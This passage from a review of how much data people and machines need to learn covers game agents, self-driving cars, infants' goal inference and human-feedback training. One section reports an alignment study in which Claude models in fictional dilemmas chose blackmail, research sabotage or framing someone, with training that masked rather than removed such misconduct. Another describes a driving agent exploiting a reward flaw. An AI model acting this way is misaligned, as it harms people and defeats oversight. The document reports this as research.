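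The two scores for GPT-6 Astra caused an argument about what the test measures. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the near-perfect result to the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. OpenAI had already argued for richer memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember why they made their last move and the extra memory gave the model no information about the games.

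When it could access its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Measured in real interactions, it therefore learned these games from less experience than the typical successful person. ARC Prize had expected that even machines that had learned to win would need much more exploration than people, but found this was wrong.

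The result doesn't control for what the two learners already knew. The model had vast pretraining, and the test had been public for five months, so the model's developers could have trained it on similar games. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with earlier ARC tests, because one of Google's models used the standard numbers for the colours in those puzzles without being told them. The people had a lifetime of experience with objects, and many had played other games.

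Machines also cost more per game than people. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest how it learned so quickly. It recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and which moves to make next, in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. Zeng, Wang and colleagues made this process more formal by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13% to 95%. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the foundation warns that people can tailor software to them. The method resembles the one used by Tsividis and colleagues' agent, except that the language model has to identify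 the objects from the coloured cells.

Smaller systems can learn this way too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a freely available language model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard. The agent tested ideas in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, without training on the test games.

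Networks that have to learn a new game by adjusting their parameters are slower. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people playing ARC-AGI-3 games to train a small world model on some games and then test it on others. They counted how many times the model had to see a rule applied, such as a tile rotating whatever lands on it, before it could predict the effect. They scored only the cells that the rule changed, because copying the previous picture gets 98.8% of all cells right.

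The model learned half of the 69 rules within 36 exposures and 62% within 100. Dreamer V3's world model, trained on the same games, learned far fewer. A rule counted as learned only once accuracy averaged over all exposures so far reached 70% and stayed there. This standard is strict, because a model that was wrong ten times and right every time after that would need 34 exposures to meet it. But people finish the first level of one game in fewer than five actions, so they must learn some rules well enough to use them from a handful of examples.

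### Does imagined practice count?

Agents that practise inside a world model look very sample-efficient because researchers count only their real steps. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to this way of counting when the purpose is to compare machines with brains. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played tens of millions of games against itself. Byrnes says that if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest inside its own model, he would still want to know about the millions of simulated games, because they are an important part of how the program became good.

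With EfficientZero V2's settings, the agent trains on 256 stored positions for each real step. If it runs a new 16-step search from each position, that makes 4,096 simulated steps for every real one, or about 410 million over the whole test. Playing that many steps at normal speed would take more than ten months without a break. The count overstates the variety of this experience, because many of the simulated steps branch off from the same few positions, but the agent clearly gets much more than two hours of practice.

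Others reply that only real interaction is scarce. A robot can break its arm in a real fall but not in an imagined one, and developers of self-driving cars use simulators for much the same reason. Imagined games also can't teach the model a rule it hasn't already learned. A chess player who has never seen a pawn captured en passant won't discover the move by playing in their head, however long they play. On this view, simulated steps turn information into skill but add no information, so they should be counted as computation rather than data.

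Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that inaccuracies in a learned model can limit how much an agent gains from simulated experience. The agent still needs some real play to expose those errors and keep its model accurate.

People may also practise offline, such as in dreams, and a count of human experience leaves that out too. Byrnes doubts that the brain does this on anywhere near the same scale. He argues that people mostly stop attending to their surroundings when they replay a memory, so the replay takes the place of new experience. To match EfficientZero V2 during two hours of play, a brain would have to simulate about 61,000 steps a second.

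Byrnes and his critics are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants a robot to learn with few accidents can ignore the imagined steps, apart from the cost of computing them. But the steps matter to whether the brain has a better learning algorithm, because an agent that needs 410 million of them may be using computation to make up for a weaker algorithm. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves, which doesn't count as action in ARC-AGI-3. People think between moves too, but nobody has measured how much of that thinking is simulation.

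## Learning to drive a car

A teenager learns to drive with 20 or 30 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla, two leading developers of self-driving cars, count their experience in hundreds of millions or billions of miles. This is probably the best-known comparison between human and machine learning, but the two figures measure different things.

The mileage figures are sound. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Tesla's figure covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which a person must watch and be ready to correct. Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026) puts the total at 10.1 billion miles in May, including nearly 3.8 billion on city streets, with 28.8 million more added every day. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), a retailer's blog post, reports that the total passed 14 billion in August.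 The estimates of how many hours a teenager needs to learn have weaker support. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 20 and Byrnes uses 30, but neither cites a study.

### Miles driven and miles learned from

Waymo's system drove most of its 271 million miles after it had learned to drive, since the company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Some of those miles also serve as training data, but the total doesn't show how many.

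*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful figure. The researchers, from Waymo, trained networks on 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all by human safety drivers.

The teenager's count has to include earlier experience. Sixteen years at 14 waking hours a day comes to about 82,000 hours. The table converts Waymo's miles to hours at 12.5 miles per hour, the average speed in the training set, and Tesla's at an assumed 30 miles per hour.

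| Driving counted | Hours | Multiple of 30 hours' practice | Multiple of 82,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, supervised | 470 million | 16 million | 5,700 |
| Waymo, driverless | 22 million | 720,000 | 265 |
| Waymo researchers' training set | 447,000 | 15,000 | 5.5 |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, even after including a person's first 16 years of life. Only Tesla's total mileage supports a gap that large, and that figure counts miles driven rather than miles used in training.

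However, the ratio of 5.5 is too low for a complete self-driving system. The networks in the study received lists of road users, lanes and traffic lights that other software had already identified, and the 447,000 hours don't include the data that software needed. Waymo's current system also learns from driverless trips. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a program called the Critic picks out poor driving from these trips, and how better alternatives then become training examples. On the human side of the comparison, most of a teenager's 82,000 hours have nothing to do with roads.

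Children watch traffic from the passenger seat for years before they learn to drive. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated how much a machine can learn from watching traffic by training networks only on the paths of other road users, then testing them on the path of the Waymo car. Ten miles of watching other road users helped the networks as much as two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. If passengers learned at the same rate, which nobody has measured, a teenager who had ridden 50,000 miles would start lessons with the equivalent of 10,000 to 15,000 miles at the wheel.

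### How well each of them drives

The learners also reach different levels of skill. Waymo reports that its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for average human drivers on similar streets, excluding freeways. For crashes that cause a serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that Waymo's cars crash less. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers; injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

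The average human crash rate includes people who have driven for decades. Newly licensed drivers crash more often than experienced ones, so 30 hours of practice is enough for a licence but not for average safety. A driving test can't measure the difference because injury crashes are so rare. At the average rate, a person has one in about 265,000 miles, and a learner covers perhaps 400 miles in 30 hours. Even a learner five times as dangerous as average would almost certainly finish those hours without an injury crash.

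Rare dangers are also why the last part of the learning curve takes so much data. Most driving data shows cars going straight, as Baniodeh and colleagues point out, so a network needs many more miles to see enough unusual cases. Someone comparing a teenager with a Waymo car is therefore comparing the early part of one curve with the end of another, where improvement takes far more data.

Waymo's low crash rate comes only partly from learning. The cars have lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and detailed maps, and a separate safety system checks each planned path against the laws of physics and traffic rules. They also don't get drunk or sleepy. People, however, can drive in a town without a detailed map of it.

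Tesla's driving software is harder to evaluate because a person is there to prevent its mistakes. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, but the two figures count crashes differently. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate of the American average depends on assumptions that could make it too high or too low. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, rejects the company's main safety claims.

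Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, which Electrek puts at about four times the human rate. The comparison may make Tesla look worse than it is, because companies report minor bumps that most drivers wouldn't. Still, billions of supervised miles don't guarantee a driver as safe as Waymo's.

### Practising in simulated traffic

Planning inside a world model greatly reduced the amount of real play that game agents needed. Both companies already train their self-driving systems with a world model, so the lack of one does not explain why those systems need so much data. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. The simulator produces the camera images and lidar readings that a car would receive, including in situations the fleet has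 never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

Waymo trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulations where other road users react to what it does, because the system can't learn how its actions affect traffic from a replay of a recorded drive. In a replay, a car that cuts in will do so whether or not the Waymo car brakes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the simulated distance in the tens of billions of miles. According to the writer Samuel Knoche, Tesla also trains its software inside a world model, made from its customers' video.

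Waymo insists that no amount of simulation can replace real driverless miles, because simulators may leave out situations that nobody thought of. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, because it has driven so many of those miles, but game agents also need some real play to keep their world models accurate.

A system that practices enough in simulation can learn to drive with very little human driving data to imitate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 650,000-parameter network by having copies of it drive among one another. Each copy gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road. That reward alone can produce driving that is effective but alarming, such as squeezing through narrow gaps at speed.

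The researchers therefore trained a second network, the imitator, to copy 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the first network for departing from it. The penalty in each situation is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible actions, where p is the imitator's probability for an action and q is the first network's. If the imitator has an 80% chance of braking and otherwise keeps going, the penalty is 1.36 when the first network has a 10% chance of braking, but 0.03 when it has a 70% chance.

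Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the network among simulated cars that repeated the movements of real ones, and compared it with SMART, a method that learns mainly by imitation.

| Method | Human driving imitated | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

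Half an hour is about what a teenager gets in a single lesson, but the network also had about 63 years of simulated practice. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations also came from recorded traffic, and the network didn't have to recognise anything from a camera. It is not yet a safe driver. It collides in 0.7% of the nine-second scenes, or about once every 21 minutes.

Researchers who want to use self-play on real streets have run into other problems. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes networks trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. They almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to get out of the way.

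### The size of the car's computer

Knoche, who disagrees with Byrnes about what the gap shows, thinks the main problem for self-driving cars may be that their networks are too small. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, but a car's network has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most 32 billion 4-bit parameters, and fewer in practice because the memory has other uses. The human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If one synapse equals one parameter, the brain is about 3,000 times as large as the largest network that could fit.

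That equation is only a rough guide. A synapse's effect varies with its chemistry and recent activity, so it may do more than a single stored number. But an artificial network can use the same parameter for every part of a picture, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for different parts of the visual field. Much of the brain also has little to do with driving. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

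Baniodeh and colleagues found only limited support for the size argument. They trained 84 networks of up to 118 million parameters, and the best network for a given amount of computation was about a fiftieth the size of the best language model for the same computation. At 4 bits per parameter, their largest network would fill less than 1% of Tesla's memory. But these networks didn't have to process camera images, and the best size for a fixed amount of computation isn't the size that needs the least data. The best size also grew quickly. With ten times the computation, the best network was about 4.3 times as large and used 2.8 times as many examples.

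A second difficulty is that a company can train a larger network on its data than the one in the car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that don't fit on board, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The car's computer may limit how well the student drives, but not how efficiently the teacher learns in a data centre. If network size were the whole explanation, a big enough teacher should already need far fewer miles of driving data.

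### Could a general learner do it in 30 hours?

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours with all of Waymo's data, so he proposes a different test. An existing general learning algorithm would first get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, such as exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books. It would then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. If it had the brain's ability to learn, it should then be able to drive like a person.

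Byrnes says that no known algorithm could do this. If one could, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He concludes that the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data. He also rejects the possible excuses that the system would be too big for a car or cost too much to train.

Waymo has tried something a little like the first half of this test by adapting Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to driving. It uses the adapted model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle or a police officer's hand signals. But Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so a faster system does the steering. This fits Byrnes's view that general experience doesn't yet transfer to driving as it does in people, but doesn't settle the matter, since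 Gemini's training was nothing like a childhood of moving around. The fact that nobody has built such a learner is also weaker evidence for his view if building one would cost more than he believes.

Knoche concedes that some ideas are missing, especially on how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks and places. But he doubts that they are exotic, or that having them would have made the companies' work much easier. He estimates about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. It might need a few standard additions to its training and would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

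Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times a teenager's 30 hours of practice but only a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If a system learned to drive from that much data, it would show that existing methods can work with much less than companies now collect. It wouldn't answer Byrnes, though, because his learner spends only 30 hours on the road and gets the rest of its experience elsewhere. Nobody has run either experiment.

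People can also learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught machines to do complex, open-ended work with the same equipment. This comparison is no fairer than comparing a learner driver's 30 hours with Waymo's mileage, because the operator already knows what a cup is and how to pick one up, and only has to learn how the controls move the arm. The robot's software has to learn all of it. But if a person can do useful work through a robot after an afternoon's practice, the robot's motors and joints can't be the main obstacle.

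## Learning what others want and what to want

Working out what someone else wants differs from coming to want things oneself. A con artist may be excellent at reading other people's goals without caring whether those people achieve them. Researchers have tested how well infants and machines infer goals from the same scenes, but nobody has made a comparable test of how they acquire their own.

### What infants expect from a reach

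In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left with a bear on the right. She repeated this until they lost interest, which takes between six and fourteen showings in this method. Then she swapped the toys' positions. In some trials the hand reached to the same side and took the bear, and in others it reached to the other side and took the ball.

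Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so Woodward measured how long they looked. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the bear, even though the movement was familiar. The effect was weaker at five months. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an arm-sized object, rather than a person's hand, touched the toy.

Infants also expect others to take efficient routes. In an experiment by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995), 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the researchers removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer if the small circle kept jumping than if it went straight across. Infants who had first watched it jump with nothing in its way did not form this expectation.

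Infants find actions with several steps harder to understand. When somebody opens a box that contains a toy, older infants infer that the person wants the toy, but younger ones do not (Woo, 2023, *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*). Young infants also fail to pull a blanket towards them to get the toy on top of it, even when they are strong enough. The abilities to understand and perform such actions therefore seem to develop together.

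By 18 months, children act on what they infer about other people's goals. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children of that age by having an adult struggle with a task in front of them, for example dropping a marker and failing to reach it. Nobody showed the children what to do or rewarded them. Over ten such tasks, 22 of the 24 helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They were less likely to return a marker that the adult had thrown down on purpose. Infants can reason about goals as early as three months, so more than a year passes before they reliably use this ability to help.

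### The same scenes for infants and networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments like these into short animations that can be shown to both infants and machines. The animations show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Eight videos first show a shape behaving consistently, for instance by always going to the same one of two objects. Two test videos follow, one that fits the shape's apparent goal and one that looks more like the earlier videos but doesn't fit the goal. An infant passes by looking longer at the video that doesn't fit, and a network passes if its worst prediction error is larger on that video.

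In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds over video calls. In the larger of two experiments, with 47 to 49 infants per task, the infants passed two of six tasks. They expected a shape to keep going to the same object after the objects had swapped places, and a shape that had taken efficient routes to keep doing so. Both results also appeared in the smaller experiment. The infants showed no significant expectations about whether a new shape would share the old one's preference, what a shape would do when its object was blocked, or whether it would fetch a key it no longer needed.

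Before the test, the networks trained on about 200,000 separate animated videos. These made up 80% of the 28,000 episodes, each with nine videos, that Gandhi and colleagues supplied. Three networks then judged which of the two test videos was less expected, a task where guessing would score 50%. They averaged between 83% and 89% on efficient movement. Two scored 48% on the swapped objects, and the third scored 26% because it had learned that the shape's goal was a particular place.

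Stojnić and colleagues compared the overall pattern of surprise across the six tasks. An imaginary viewer who found both videos equally surprising every time would have resembled the infants more closely than any of the networks did. They also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect even a previously inefficient shape to become efficient in a new setting. The evidence for this is thin, because the infants' looking times in that task did not differ significantly and the argument relies on finding no clear difference from the task with the efficient shape.

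The benchmark matches the scenes and the question for infants and networks, but not their earlier experience. Comparing the infants' eight videos with the networks' 200,000 leaves that experience out. Gandhi and colleagues describe the training videos as a generous stand-in for an infant's brief familiarisation in the laboratory, and they acknowledge that infants arrive with earlier knowledge. At 10 waking hours a day, an 11-month-old has been awake for about 3,300 hours, often near people who were reaching for things, whereas the networks had seen only shapes on a grid.

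These networks are also old. Hein and Diepold found that a newer type of network matched the infants more closely, though it still made characteristic errors (*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*).

### Reading intentions from real video

Current models have learned from far more than shapes on a grid, but they are still worse than people at inferring intentions from ordinary video. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about pictures and silent clips, such as why a person stops chasing a bus. The answers are implied rather than shown. On the questions about social understanding, people scored 89.1% and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 46.1%. Twenty-one of the models scored lower on social understanding than on any of the other three areas tested.

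Progress has been quick, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 27.3% on the same social questions. Software that let models inspect the material repeatedly also helped, raising Claude Fable 5.1's social score by 22 points on a subset of the test.

Many of the model's errors occur before any reasoning about minds. Guo and colleagues classified its wrong answers to questions about people's intentions, beliefs and emotions. Of these, 39% came from missing a decisive clue, 22% from misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role, and only 23% from misreading the intention itself.

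People scored high partly because of how the questions were chosen. Guo and colleagues kept 15% of the questions they wrote and dropped any on which reviewers disagreed. They warn that the results measure agreement with their annotators rather than the truth about the people filmed, and that the annotators may share assumptions that people elsewhere do not.

In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with 8,000 questions about real videos. Eleven people averaged 90.6%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 57.3%. Fine-tuning a small model on 1,409 examples about intentions raised its score on such questions by 7.3 points, while the same number of examples about physical motion raised it by 4.3. A few thousand examples evidently help, but these gains are much smaller than the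 gap of more than 30 points between people and the best model.

The gap is much smaller when the test lists the possible goals. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded 348 people wearing camera glasses as they acted out everyday situations, such as standing over a recycling bin with an unfamiliar kind of packaging. People picked the wearer's goal from four options correctly 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. When models had to come up with the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. A list of four options makes the task much easier because it rules out everything else a person at a recycling bin might want.

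### How one reach can be enough

Bayes' rule, which an earlier section applied to the meanings of words, also shows how a few actions can reveal a goal. Here the likelihood is the probability that someone with a particular goal would take those actions.

Suppose a person who wants the ball reaches for it 90% of the time, and a person who wants the bear reaches for the ball by mistake 10% of the time. A reach for the ball is then 9 times as likely from someone who wants the ball. If the two goals seemed equally likely beforehand, one reach makes the odds 9 to 1 that the person wants the ball, a probability of 90%. A second reach makes the odds 81 to 1, or about 99%. The table shows how much these probabilities depend on the prior.

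| Prior probability of "wants the ball" | After one reach | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |

The calculation treats each reach as a separate choice. If the person is merely repeating a habit, the second reach adds less.

The likelihoods come from assuming that people act fairly efficiently, as Gergely and Csibra's infants also expected. Under that assumption, effort is evidence of what a person wants. If the ball is on a high shelf and the bear is within easy reach, a person who wants the bear will hardly ever climb up for the ball. If the probability of climbing is 85% for someone who wants the ball and 1% for someone who wants the bear, a single climb makes the odds 85 to 1 that the person wants the ball.

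*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies this method to the animations. Its model starts with priors about what shapes tend to want and how efficiently they move, then uses the eight videos to infer a particular shape's preferences. The model was nearly always right on most of the tasks, so suitable priors can replace a great deal of training. But as Stojnić and colleagues point out, a video doesn't label which shapes are agents and which are objects, and a Bayesian model needs that information.

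Bayes' rule also implies that the eight videos could not have taught the infants whether the person wanted the ball or wanted to go left. While the ball stays on the left, both goals predict the same reaches, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of repetitions can favour either goal. The infants who expected the hand to follow the ball must have had that preference before they watched the videos, from inheritance or from months of watching people. The network that scored 26% saw the same eight videos, but its predictions favoured going left.

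### Many goals fit the same behaviour

This ambiguity goes well beyond objects and places. A person who takes the ball and leaves the bear may like balls or dislike bears, and Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that researchers have usually assumed that infants infer the liking. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, asked whether 12-month-olds take a reach to be aimed at one particular object or at anything of its kind. Beliefs add further possibilities: somebody who opens an empty drawer may want a fork and believe there is one inside, or may know the drawer is empty and want somewhere to put the forks.

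Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) showed how serious the problem is in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is about how to work out from an agent's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. Even if the agent always acts perfectly, anything it does is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, because all actions would then be equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule favouring rewards under which the observed actions are clearly better than the alternatives. That rule is a prior, because nothing in the behaviour itself supports it.

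Because real people make mistakes, their behaviour has more possible explanations. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the product of a set of goals and a way of pursuing them. Someone who keeps taking the ball may want it and choose sensibly. They may instead want the bear and always choose the worst available action, or want nothing and act by reflex. All three explanations predict the same reaches, so more observation cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one, so choosing the simplest does not settle the matter either.

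People rarely notice the problem, presumably because they assume that others want roughly what they would want themselves and are reasonably good at getting it. They can also ask, but understanding the answer requires similar assumptions, such as that the speaker is sincere. Much of the human advantage in inferring goals may therefore come from sharing a body, needs and a way of life with the person being watched, rather than from learning faster.

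### Where a child's own goals come from

Working out that somebody wants the ball does not make a person want it too. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, and Byrnes, the AI safety researcher, both think that inherited rewards do much to shape what people come to want. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone suggested that AI researchers have paid too little attention to how many specific rewards and training signals evolution built into the brain.

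Byrnes describes the brain as having two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything during life. The workings of the smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, are largely inherited. This inherited part reacts to things like sweetness, pain and friendly faces. The learning part gets better at predicting these reactions, and plans it expects to turn out well become attractive.

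Fear of spiders illustrates the process. An inherited circuit may respond to small, dark, scuttling things. The learning part of the brain comes to predict that response using everything the person knows, including language, so the words "there's a spider on your back" eventually become frightening even if the person hasn't seen one. Genes can hold only a limited amount of information, and this process doesn't require them to specify anything about English.

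Social rewards could work the same way. Byrnes proposes that people have an inherited drive to win the approval of those they admire, and that imagined approval is rewarding too. A girl who looks up to her older sister may take up football because the sister respects footballers, and practise even when nobody is watching. If this is right, a child can acquire a lasting goal from a few encounters with one person.

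The theory is plausible, but researchers have not yet identified most of the brain circuits it requires for social drives. It's even less clear how much these drives explain why people need so little data. They could certainly help when learning depends on action. Game-playing agents made no progress in Freeway because random play almost never earned a point, while a child who enjoys novelty and praise gets useful feedback long before finishing anything difficult. Inherited interests may also improve the data infants learn from by drawing them towards faces and speech.

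However, rewards alone can't supply much knowledge. A smile that means only "good" rather than "bad" carries at most one bit, far too little to teach the grammar of a language or the way a cup looks from behind. The network trained on children's head-camera video learned about motion and objects by prediction, without rewards. Byrnes himself attributes people's speed at learning to drive to a better learning algorithm. Inherited rewards seem to explain what people learn to care about better than they explain why people need so few examples to learn it.

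### How many human judgements machines needed

Developers have usually given machines goals by asking people to compare pieces of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. For each comparison, the person watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

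A second network, the reward model, learned to score every clip so that the scores explained people's choices. If one clip scores r₁ and another r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). If the first scores 2.2 higher, this probability is 90%, so the person is 9 times as likely to choose it as the second, as with the reach for the ball. The robot then practised on its own to get high scores.

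Language models needed many more judgements. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had about 40 contractors rank answers to some 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs each time and about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in all. Meta reported more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

In 2022, Anthropic instead had a model judge the harmfulness of answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The original had fewer than 350 words (*Living constitutions*, 2026). The model could apply such a short list only because pretraining had already taught it what words such as "harmful" mean, and people still judged how helpful the answers were.

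### Which lessons carried over

Counting judgements reveals little about whether the resulting goals hold up in situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different material.

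| Fine-tuning material | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice came from ordinary conversations in which the AI helped people think through whether to break a rule or avoid oversight to reach a reasonable goal. Training on this advice matched the results of training on the test-like material with a 28th of the text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly improved the test score, which made misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere.

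The content of the advice mattered more than the quantity. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which by then was much longer. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. This may be because reasons apply to more situations than examples do. An explanation of why people need to be able to oversee an AI covers many cases besides blackmailing an engineer.

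Training on stories of well-behaved AIs and invented documents about the constitution also helped, although neither resembled the tests. Together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues think the untrained model treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and acted as fictional AIs tend to. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

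If they are right, it took 3 million tokens to change which of its many learned patterns of behaviour the model followed. That figure doesn't measure how much data the model needed to learn ethics, because Claude wrote the good advice itself and must already have known most of what it contained.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between pretraining and the later stages. The documents about bad behaviour made a model worse on tests close to their subject, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic conversations and tasks, the kind of document the model was trained on made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning. The two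 companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also had narrow effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* is therefore evidence that some training material carries over to new situations much better than other material, but it doesn't prove that the problem is solved.

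### Why values have no learning curve yet

No study has counted how many of the words, looks and consequences in a childhood teach a child what to value, so we can't calculate a meaningful ratio between the child's data and the model's. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the model's 3 million tokens come to 2.25 million words. Two-year-olds in the study of 84 families heard an average of 6.3 million words a year, so they would hear that many in a little over four months, but most of what they hear is about everyday things such as shoes and lunch. Comparing word counts also leaves out the child's drive to be liked and the trillions of words of other people's moral arguments that the model starts with.

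The human performance level is also unknown. Kutasov and colleagues ran the same dilemmas repeatedly, so they could measure that Claude's misconduct fell to about 1%. Nobody has put teenagers through equivalent temptations that they believed were real and recorded how often they resorted to blackmail. Such an experiment would be unethical, and it still wouldn't show how much of their good behaviour came from each of upbringing, inherited feelings and fear of getting caught.

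## Training language models on little text with unlimited computation

No one has yet measured a learning curve for values, but text prediction has some of the best-measured curves in machine learning. These curves show how much of the gap between people and language models comes from how developers have chosen to train. Text used to be plentiful and computation expensive, so developers gave their models more new text instead of training them to learn as much as possible from each page. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Several groups have therefore studied how little text a model needs if computation is unlimited.

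### How much text a bigger model saves

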